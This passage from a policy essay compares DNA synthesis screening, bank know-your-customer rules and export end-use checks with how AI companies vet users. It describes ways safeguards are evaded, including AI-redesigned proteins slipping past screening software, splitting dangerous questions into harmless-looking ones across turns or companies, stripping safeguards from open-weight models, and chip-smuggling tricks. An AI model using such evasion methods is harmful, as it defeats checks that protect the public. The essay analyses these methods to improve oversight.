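| IGSC protocol (2009, updated 2017) | In use | Members, by their own commitment |
| ISO 20688-2, an international technical standard (2024) | Published | Nobody, unless a government or contract requires it |
| US national policy (November 2026) | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 | Recipients of federal life science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
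| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Before Congress | Nobody yet; S. 3741 would extend screening to the private sector |
| UK screening guidance (October 2024) | Published | Nobody |
| EU Biotech Act (proposed December 2025) | Under consideration, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; it would cover all businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Stalled | Nobody yet; it would make screening compulsory |

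The EU proposal has the heaviest penalty, fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. In the US, NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. Without a law, a later president could revise the policy.

A funding rule can affect suppliers abroad. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to stay eligible for US research grants. US buyers purchase 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so many foreign companies have a similar reason to comply.

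Biologists welcomed the new policy with reservations, according to a *Science* report relayed by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford University thought the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new DNA-making machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange old ones but don't have to.

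### Two tests of the checks

In October 2023, when screening was still voluntary in the US, Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested 38 suppliers, with the FBI's approval, by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that 36 of the companies shipped the fragments. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 36 included 12 of the 13 IGSC members tested.

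The researchers had disguised the orders lightly, so the test does not show how suppliers would have treated an undisguised request. The test also predates the 2024 framework, so it is unclear how well it represents the industry today. Each company sent fragments, and a buyer would need laboratory skills to turn them into a virus. IFP calls the method "hotly debated" but says that other studies support the general finding that screening is inadequate. Their authors have kept those studies private for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check them.

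The failure of customer screening is harder to excuse. The buyer was an organisation that did no laboratory experiments, and it asked for delivery to an office, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish Flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Disguising the sequence hid neither fact, yet only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

There is some evidence that this problem outlasted the 2024 framework. The IFP essay reports that in 2025 its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome sent to a shared office, and the supplier asked no questions. This was a single order for a short piece, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

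The other test concerned the screening software, which looked for similarity to known threats. Genes contain the instructions for proteins, and AI design tools can propose new versions of a protein that may do the same job with a different sequence. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues reported that such tools could redesign proteins of concern so that the software no longer recognised them reliably, because the new versions were less similar to the known threats.

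The developers then updated the software, which reduced the weakness but did not remove it. Zakaria and colleagues report that the updated programs gave uneven results in later tests, and that fragments of redesigned sequences were still difficult to detect.

Escaping detection helps an attacker only if the redesigned protein still works. When researchers made a few harmless proteins that AI had redesigned in a similar way, the proteins did not reliably keep their function. IFP concludes that AI redesign is not yet the most urgent problem, since an attacker can buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. That is sensible for now, but the study used design tools from about 2023, and newer ones may do better.

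Both tests support checking every customer properly, including those whose orders look harmless. If a supplier checks customers only when the software flags an order, a dangerous order that the software misses will escape the customer check too.

### How a DNA order differs from an AI request

Sequence screening corresponds to AI companies' classifiers, since both check what the customer is asking for, and customer screening corresponds to vetting users. DNA suppliers have more time than AI companies to use these defences.

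A DNA supplier has the whole sequence before it makes anything, so it can hold the order for a few days while someone calls the customer's biosafety office. The customer gains nothing until the order ships.

An AI model answers within seconds, and the user can build on that answer in the next question. The purpose of a conversation may become clear only after twenty harmless-looking exchanges, and by then the AI company cannot take back the earlier answers. It could hold some requests for human review, but researchers who had to wait a day for each reply would lose much of the benefit of using AI.

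A DNA supplier can ask why a laboratory needs a particular gene, and a biologist can check whether the explanation makes sense. AI companies, by contrast, do most of their vetting in advance. They usually approve a customer for a type of work, such as vaccine development, without knowing what the customer will ask over the following months.

DNA suppliers can also define what is dangerous more easily. About 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause disease in people, and only a small fraction of them could threaten public health, agriculture or national security. Even so, suppliers have long used different lists, so a customer whom one company refuses may be able to buy from another. An industry group has now sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and under the new US policy NIST will maintain an official list.

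Nobody could write a similar list of dangerous questions for an AI model, because a user can ask for the same information in countless ways. AI-designed proteins are bringing this problem to DNA screening. If many different sequences can do the same harm, a list of known dangerous sequences becomes less useful, and the screening software has to predict what a new sequence would do.

Benchtop synthesisers let customers make DNA in their own laboratories. They resemble open-weight models in that customers can use them without placing an order. The new US policy requires new machines to block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Manufacturers can build this check into the hardware, whereas users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

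### Suppliers that don't screen

If a careful DNA synthesis or AI company turns a customer away, the customer can go to a less careful one, as the Chinese lab Zhipu did when it gave up on copying Claude Fable's hacking skills. According to Zakaria and colleagues, outsiders can identify screening at only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers. Others may screen without advertising it, so the number that screen is probably higher.

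IFP argues that screening can deter attackers even if some suppliers are careless, provided that attackers cannot tell which ones. Every order would then carry a risk of being reported to the police, so some attackers would not try. The essay compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped US police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, although fewer than 2% of cars had it.

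To estimate the effect, the authors worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a mathematical model of a determined attacker. At each step, the attacker may give up, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or get caught. An attacker who fails without getting caught can try again. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% made little difference in the model, but protection improved quickly once the share passed 50–60%. The authors therefore aim for 80%.

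The argument gives governments a reason to act before every country agrees, but it relies heavily on secrecy. Under the new US policy, researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker could use the same information to avoid those suppliers. The essay's model is also available only on request, and the essay does not give the probabilities behind it, so readers cannot see how much of the result comes from assuming that attackers are easily deterred.

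Deterrence is even weaker for AI than for DNA synthesis. A DNA order needs a delivery address, which investigators can follow up after a failed attempt. Someone who asks a downloaded open-weight model a dangerous question doesn't risk being reported, because no company sees the attempt. A company that runs the model on its own servers can record the request and report the user, but the record helps little if the account is fake.

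### Who pays for screening

A supplier that screens customers pays for staff and software, delivers some orders late and loses some customers. Everyone benefits from the lower risk of an epidemic, including competitors that spend nothing on screening and can offer lower prices and faster delivery. AI companies face the same problem when they refuse requests that a competitor will answer.

The expense appears worthwhile for society as a whole. IFP cites an analysis in which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience estimated that compulsory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, with a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. These figures depend on very uncertain estimates of how often pandemics happen and how many of them screening would prevent.

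Some suppliers have asked for binding rules because these would make their competitors pay for screening too. The US companies Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills. In a June 2026 open letter, researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for compulsory screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also asked Congress to make screening compulsory. His company would benefit because DNA suppliers that stop dangerous orders would limit the harm if OpenAI's own safeguards failed.

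Compulsory screening could also give large suppliers an advantage over small ones, which have fewer staff to deal with the rules. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that small suppliers buy screening from specialist firms instead of building their own systems. Public standards from NIST would help small suppliers judge whether such a service works.

Sharing the customer check would save more than sharing the sequence check, because the customer check costs more. A researcher who orders from three suppliers currently has to pass three customer checks. IFP proposes a single credential that researchers could use with both DNA suppliers and AI companies, and Sentinel Bio is supporting work on one. The credential could also reveal suspicious behaviour that no single company would notice. But a dishonest applicant who obtained it would pass the customer check at every company that accepted it.

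## Know-your-customer rules in banking

The law requires banks to check their customers, whereas many DNA suppliers can still choose whether to do so. Governments began to impose this duty on banks in the 1980s and 1990s because criminals need banks to move large sums, especially across borders. The rules are meant to stop money laundering, or making the proceeds of crime look like legal income.

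The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body created in 1989, sets the know-your-customer standards, and nearly every country has written them into national law. According to *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), national authorities can punish a bank that ignores the rules, and the FATF can blacklist a country where too many banks do.

### From the first check to a report

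Bankers call know-your-customer checks "customer due diligence". If a small consulting company applies for an account, the bank first asks for its registered address and proof that it exists, such as a certificate of incorporation.

The bank then has to find the beneficial owner, the real person who controls the company. Criminals often use shell companies, which do no business of their own but can hold accounts and property. If the bank knows only the company's name, police who trace a payment to the account cannot tell who controls it. The bank therefore asks for a verified copy of the owner's passport or another government photo ID. It also has to make sure that this person is not a stand-in, which a passport cannot prove.

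Next, the bank rates the customer's risk based on signs such as their home country and behaviour. Someone who walks into a branch with a suitcase of cash may not have broken any law, but the bank should ask for more proof of identity and for evidence of where the money came from. It should also report the visit and, if necessary, turn the customer away.

The duty continues after the account opens. The bank monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones to a state agency, which in the US is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). US banks must also report large cash transactions. Levi (2020) explains in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* that some customers try to avoid these reports by keeping each deposit below the threshold, for example $10,000. A bank can catch this only by looking at the deposits together. Attackers use much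 the same trick on AI models when they split a dangerous question into harmless-looking ones.

A bank that neglects these duties can face heavy penalties. US law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering programme, according to *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*. Levi reports that regulators fined financial institutions $36 billion between 2008 and 2019.

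### Thousands of requests for anonymous companies

The best-known test of the rules examined agents who set up and sell shell companies. Under FATF standards, authorities must be able to identify a company's real owner, which in practice depends on the agent asking for identity documents. Many countries, including the US, did not regulate these agents when the test was done.

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries in about 2010 and 2011. Each consultant asked to set up a company, stressed confidentiality, and asked about the price and the identity documents required. The researchers randomly assigned different versions of the email so that differences in the replies would reflect how risky the customer appeared.

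The low-risk consultants came from countries such as Norway and New Zealand. The corruption-risk consultants came from countries such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk consultants were citizens of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other consultants offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The table gives the results for the international sample, which included only a few US agents.

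| Consultant | Emails | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Offered extra payment | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

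Agents were more likely to ignore the riskier consultants, so some of them noticed the danger. But those who replied were hardly more likely to ask the riskier consultants for certified ID. They asked for it in about 34% of replies to low-risk consultants, 33% for corruption risk and 37% for terrorism risk. One agent offered to keep a terrorism-risk consultant's company anonymous "for an extra $25".

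Across the whole experiment, 48% of replies did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none. In a separate US sample, 77.3% of emails got no answer. Of the US agents who replied, 41.5% asked for no identity documents, compared with 16.5% internationally. Agents in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the US and Britain.

This last result gives some support to regulation, because rich countries had put pressure on tax havens to tighten their laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the experiment's results with a database of national laws. Places with stricter laws tended to have more careful agents, although the laws accounted for only about 17% of the differences between places.

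The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. The share of emails that led to an offer without any ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The second round included different agents, so compliance may not have actually declined. But the results showed no sign of improvement after a decade in which many countries had tightened their rules.

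One popular reform was the public register of beneficial owners. These registers did not require proof, and the British one listed a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". AI companies also risk accepting false information when they rely on an applicant's own statement about its security or its authority to test a system.

### Banks that refuse instead of checking

Banks face closer supervision than company-formation agents. To test whether they also check customers better, Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real companies in places with different reputations and asked about 5,000 banks for accounts. They sent 15,563 emails and got replies to 22.7%. About three quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless test message, so suspicion was not the main reason for the low reply rate.

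Most signs of risk made little difference to the banks' answers. The two strongest warnings, a link to Pakistan and an explicit demand for secrecy, led to more refusals, but banks did not ask for the owner's ID more often. The banks seemed to simply accept or reject customers, although the rules call for closer checks on risky ones.

Greed does not explain this well, because banks were no keener on a company with a turnover of $30 million than on one with $500,000. The researchers attribute it instead to the fixed routines that large organisations use for new customers, which leave little room for judging each case. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), a later version of the study, kept the main finding that banks distinguished between high- and low-risk companies only marginally, if at all.

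An email exchange is only the start of an application, and a bank might examine a risky company more closely before opening the account. But other evidence also suggests that banks often vet customers poorly. In a 2011 review by the British regulator, over half of the banks had failed to make the required extra checks on high-risk customers, and some explained that the customers were "very nice". In 2019, David Lewis, the FATF's executive secretary, complained of "a 100% failure rate" in banks' preventive measures and said that the work too often became box-ticking.

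The banks' record suggests that OpenAI's plan to automate its vetting by objective criteria could lead it to treat risky applicants much like any others, unless the criteria themselves trigger a closer look.

### How much criminal money the rules stop

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) gives the most pessimistic estimate, that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to the figures behind this estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and that his findings "cannot be definitive".

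Seizures are also an incomplete measure of the rules' effect. They leave out crimes that people decided not to commit because the money would be too hard to use, and money that criminals kept out of banks for fear of a report. This is a fair objection to Pol's percentage, but it doesn't show that the rules deter many people. Levi notes that when the FATF reviews a country, it asks for counts of reports, prosecutions and confiscations, while the preventive effects are "assumed rather than measured".

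More recent work has not settled the matter. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, evaluated the system by several methods and judged it expensive and apparently "far from effective", though they too found its effects hard to measure. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied US banks' reports of suspicious activity and concluded that lax banks and criminal customers tend to find each other. If so, a few careless banks can undo much of what careful ones achieve. DNA suppliers that don't screen pose the same danger.

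### TD Bank's ignored warnings

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, had an anti-money-laundering programme that looked adequate on paper. Federal regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly warned that it was not monitoring transactions properly. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), senior executives nevertheless held the budget flat, and the bank postponed or cancelled improvements. From at least 2014 until late 2022, it added no new patterns for its monitoring system to look for, even as it introduced products such as the payment service Zelle.

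Between January 2018 and April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One of them brought in large amounts of cash and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Five employees helped another network by issuing dozens of bank cards, which it used to withdraw money in Colombia. More than $5 billion passed through certain accounts after the bank had decided to close them.

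TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion to resolve the criminal case. Prosecutors sought the maximum daily fine, the first time they had done so against a financial institution. FinCEN separately imposed a $1.3 billion penalty and appointed an independent monitor for four years.

The bank was punished, but only after nearly a decade of failures that its regulators knew about. The law firm Troutman describes a similar case, in which a US broker-dealer received a $125 million penalty after failing to fix monitoring problems identified in 2018. More than 50,000 foreign currency transfers went unmonitored as a result.

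An AI company has similar reasons to limit monitoring, which costs money and annoys legitimate customers. It also needs to update its monitoring more often than a bank does, because each new model may have capabilities that the old checks were not designed to detect.

### Honest customers who lose their accounts

Strict penalties can make banks too cautious with customers who bring in little money. A small charity that sends money to a war zone may be honest, but the bank has to examine its transfers and could face a fine if it misses something. If the checks and the risk of a fine cost more than the account earns, the bank saves money by closing the account, which bankers call de-risking.

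Levi reports that individuals, businesses and charities have all lost accounts in this way, and that nobody has done much to link the closures to a reduction in crime. People and companies in a country that the FATF lists for weak controls may also find it harder and more expensive to get a bank to handle international payments.

The bank experiment contains small examples of the same problem. The companies were real and belonged to one of the researchers, who did the consulting work described in the emails, so a bank that rejected a company because of its link to Pakistan was rejecting an honest customer.

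For an AI company, the equivalent is a freelance security tester or a five-person laboratory on a cheap subscription. Properly vetting one may cost more than the applicant will ever pay, and a mistake could be very damaging. Cheaper checks, like the AI-assisted screening of DNA customers, would help. A duty to give reasons and hear appeals would also help but add to the expense.

### The attempt to extend the rules to cloud computing

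In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024) traces the proposal to a January 2021 executive order on foreign hackers. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal also drew on President Biden's later order on AI.

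According to the law firm Blank Rome, the proposal would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run written programmes for identifying customers, as banks do, and to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let Commerce restrict access for particular foreigners or whole jurisdictions. The identity checks were aimed at foreign customers, but a provider would probably have had to ask everyone for some information to find out who was foreign.

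The proposal had not become law by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI rules. In November 2026, Commerce issued a narrower rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

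A data centre operator cannot apply the new rule without knowing who controls the company that rents the chips, although the rule creates no general duty to identify cloud customers. A Chinese firm could try to hide behind a shell company in another country, as a money launderer would.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes going much further, with identity checks on buyers of AI computing power and tracking of chips after sale, as part of a worldwide system that could halt the training of dangerous models. Such checks might catch someone building a large model, but they would reveal little about a person who asks an existing model for help with an attack.

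### What AI companies can borrow

Risk rating carries over well to AI. A company can ask little of someone who wants help with defensive work and much more of someone who wants to test a power grid, as Anthropic already does with its tiers. It could also copy the researchers' method by sending its own reviewers fake applications, some with obvious warning signs, to see whether they check the risky ones more carefully.

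Ongoing monitoring and the concept of the beneficial owner also apply to AI companies. Moonshot secretly forwarded requests to Claude, which is a good reason for AI companies to ask who is really using an account, and to keep asking after approving the customer.

Banks report suspicious activity to FinCEN, which receives reports from many banks and can therefore connect accounts that look harmless on their own. AI companies can warn each other and contact the police, as Anthropic has done, but they have no common agency that collects reports on suspicious customers. Without one, a user can spread an attack over several companies' models so that each company sees only part of it.

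Banks in the same country also share a legal definition of the offence they are looking for. Money laundering laws concern the proceeds of crime, though banks still need judgement to decide what is suspicious. By contrast, asking an AI model for an exploit is often legal, and each AI company decides which requests break its own rules. A law requiring AI companies to report suspicious customers would first have to define what counts as suspicious, or it could lead to thousands of reports about security testers doing their jobs.

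## End-use checks in export control

Unlike a bank, which can monitor an account for as long as it stays open, an exporter usually loses sight of a product once it ships. Governments that restrict dual-use exports therefore vet buyers before the sale and sometimes visit them afterwards. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does both, and calls the visits end-use checks. Its officers check whether the item is where the buyer said it would be and whether the buyer is using it as promised.

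### Licences, end-use statements and lists

An exporter may need a licence because of the product, the destination, the buyer or the intended use. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 applications and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

According to the Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide*, exporters of many controlled goods worth more than $50,000 must also ask the Chinese buyer to get an end-user statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. The statement records who will use the goods and for what, so inspectors can later compare it with what they find.

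The seller must also watch for warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. A product that normally needs no licence requires one if the seller knows that it is meant for Chinese military intelligence. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors say that a company called Janford Realtor acted as the buyer of graphics processors bound for China, although it had never completed a property deal. A seller who looked into the company would have had good reason to question why an estate agent was buying AI chips.

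BIS can fine a company up to about $374,000 or twice the value of an illegal sale, whichever is greater. The agency's head of enforcement told Congress that this was too little to deter violators (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). In October 2026, US officials reportedly pointed to gaps in the chipmaker Nvidia's own safeguards against smuggling (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

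BIS publishes lists of buyers that require extra caution. Exporters generally need a licence to supply even ordinary goods to a company on the Entity List, which covers threats to US national security or foreign policy. BIS granted only 16 new licences for such companies in the last nine months of 2025. The Unverified List names companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through a check.

A company in China with a record of purely civilian use can apply to become a validated end-user, which lets its suppliers ship it specified goods without a licence for each sale. AI access tiers work similarly, since the AI company approves a customer once for a type of work.

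Validated status can also end, as it did for three facilities in China at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. BIS considered the arrangement a loophole that let chipmaking equipment reach Korean- and Taiwanese-owned factories in China without a licence. Suppliers now need licences, and BIS controls the factories' capacity and level of technology.

### What inspectors do and find

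A BIS specialist first picks a shipment that looks risky from trade records, licences and intelligence reports. An officer arranges a visit with the US embassy and the foreign government, inspects the goods in person and collects evidence. A supervisor then approves one of three ratings:

- **Favourable:** the buyer is following the licence and the export rules.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorised use or diversion.
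- **Unverified:** the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused to cooperate or nobody could find the business.

After an unfavourable or unverified result, the specialist should put the buyer on an internal watch list so that future licence applications get a closer look. An unfavourable result should also lead to a preliminary investigation.

BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, all but 54 after the goods had shipped. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks. The agency had 11 such officers in fiscal 2022 and 2023. By July 2026, it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted money for 65, according to its head, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. He told Congress that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The shortage persists even though BIS's funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and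 2024, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

The most detailed recent results come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026). It covers 676 checks for possible diversion to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 38 of them (5.6%) unfavourable and 94 (13.9%) unverified, and cited the combined rate, almost 20%, as proof that the checks work. The checks did uncover violations, but the rate is a poor guide to exports in general because specialists choose shipments that already look suspicious.

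The State Department runs a separate programme of end-use checks for weapons exports. Fewer than a third of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 were unfavourable, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The auditors found that BIS did not always act on bad results. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had not led to an investigation. BIS never added 15 of the 94 unverified buyers to the watch list, and it took 706 days to add another. The eight specialists who chose what to check searched millions of shipping records with spreadsheets and used different methods. A senior official compared the search to "finding a needle in a haystack". BIS agreed to write clearer procedures but refused to work out how many risky shipments it should check, arguing that a target would encourage staff to rush.

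### Getting into sites in China

US officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a buyer in China. The two governments agreed on procedures for these visits in 2004, but China's Ministry of Commerce often obstructed the visits, according to former BIS officials cited in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better’ End-Use Checks in China* (2022). By October 2022, China had not allowed a check in over two years.

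That month, BIS introduced two deadlines, according to JD Supra. If a check doesn't happen within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS begins adding the buyer to the Unverified List. If the host government still prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS begins moving the buyer to the Entity List. This gave Chinese companies a strong reason to want an inspection, and Pan reported in the South China Morning Post that some were contacting US officials to arrange one. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

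A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026), shows the increase. Its figures include Hong Kong, where most of the checks in fiscal 2021 and 2022 probably took place.

| Fiscal year | Checks after shipment | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Checks per 100,000 exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 million | 5.4 |
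| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 million | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 million | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 million | 12.5 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 million | 9.7 |

These rates look worse than they are, because many exports are harmless goods that need no inspection. But BIS did not finish all the checks it had chosen to do. Of the 642 in the table, 99 were still open in its records months or years later, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but objected to the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement.

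The deadlines worked because the companies wanted to keep buying US goods. But the deadlines also hurt an honest company if its government blocks the visit. Anthropic's rules on security access create a similar problem for applicants whose governments might force them to share that access.

### How AI chips reached barred buyers

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the company receives them in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed this in May 2026. In January 2026, BIS became more willing to license chips such as Nvidia's H200 for China. It now decides case by case, and exporters must certify several facts, including who will use the chips remotely from certain countries (Mayer Brown, 2026).

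Until November 2026, however, a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore could often get the same chips without a licence, which made Southeast Asian companies useful intermediaries.

The largest case concerns servers made by the US company Super Micro. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw, its Taiwan manager Steven Chang and a broker, Willy Sun, with conspiring to smuggle servers worth about $2.5 billion to China. The servers contained Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, according to Fortune (2026). They were often assembled in the US and shipped to Taiwan. They then went to a Southeast Asian company that posed as the final customer, and brokers sent them on to China, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

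The indictment also describes how the group got past inspections. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say that the team saw dummy machines and that the real ones had already left for China. In December, just before a Commerce Department visit, Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to other machines. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while pretending to work for the buyer's law firm.

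Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on November 12, 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, whose chief executive says the accused deceived the company.

If the allegations are true, the inspectors should have tested the servers instead of relying on stickers, which show only which machine someone claims to have. Switching on a sample of the servers and giving them a task would have exposed the dummies.

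Prosecutors have described similar methods in other cases. A Houston warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". In October 2026, federal agents arrested a Californian accused of helping to smuggle servers worth over $300 million (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). In August, Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with newer Nvidia chips, 74 of which prosecutors believe reached China. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Sellers rely on their staff to notice warning signs, so an insider can defeat the whole system.

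Court cases give only a rough idea of the total. Even for Super Micro, the range is wide. The intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, while the indictment specifies about $510 million that went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, according to Converge Digest. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up the value of four US cases. If the charges are correct, the sum is a minimum, because it leaves out shipments that investigators missed. It is also in dollars, which are hard to convert into numbers of chips because prices differ between models.

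On November 16, 2026, BIS extended the licence requirement to advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers that have a US headquarters. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters must still report sales under the exception. The new requirement lets BIS examine an intermediary before the chips leave, but it also gives an understaffed agency more applications to review.

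### Chips that confirm their location

Some US lawmakers and researchers want chips to have features that help verify their location. In one design, a server in a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is inconclusive, since ordinary network delays could explain it.

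Such a test could have shown that something was wrong in the Super Micro case. The dummy servers could not have replied, and the real servers in China would have been too far away to answer a server in Southeast Asia quickly enough. A smuggler could still disconnect the chips from the internet, so BIS would have to treat a missing reply as a reason to visit the site.

A chip's location does not show who is using it. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have trained AI models on chips in Malaysian and Thai data centres. An inspector there would find every server in the right place. BIS's November rule on remote access addresses this problem by focusing on the data centre's customers.

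### A shipped chip and a hosted model

BIS can punish a smuggler and block future sales, but it cannot retrieve a server from a data centre in China. An AI company that keeps its model on its own machines can end a customer's access at once, as the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed. The company can also log every request, whereas BIS checked only about one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024.

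The AI company has much less control over the model's answers. If the model writes an exploit, the customer can copy it, sell it or use it months later against a system the company has never heard of. The exploit is then as hard to recall as a smuggled chip, and harder to trace because it has no serial number.

Logs also cannot confirm what a customer says about the work. A penetration tester's requests may identify the target, but they don't show whether its owner agreed to the test. A biologist's questions may be consistent with a vaccine project even if there is no such project.

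In an end-use check, someone visits the customer to see how exported goods are being used. The AI programmes have no equivalent. Anthropic asks red teams for evidence of their past work and procedures before it admits them, and OpenAI requires biology customers to name a person who must report misuse. Both companies monitor what customers ask, but neither inspects customers' premises or compares a finished project with the one described in the application.

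Much of this checking could be done remotely. An AI company could pick a few security tests each month, ask to see the client's written permission, and compare the systems the permission covers with the targets in the logs. The company should find the client's contact details itself, since Sun allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant. For biology, it could ask an institution's biosafety committee which experiments it had approved, and visit a few of the laboratories with the most permissive access.

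These checks would intrude on honest customers. Security firms promise their clients confidentiality, and a drug company may not want a visit from an AI company that runs its own biology laboratory. Checks would therefore be easier to justify in the highest tiers, where one dishonest customer could do the most damage.

AI companies could also adopt the unverified rating. If a customer did not cooperate with a check, the company could restore the ordinary safeguards until it got an answer, without proving misuse. It could do this the same day, whereas BIS may need two 60-day periods and can only restrict future purchases. Some honest testers would lose access because their client refused to talk, so the company would need to accept other evidence, such as a signed contract with the confidential parts removed.

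## The US government decides who may use frontier models

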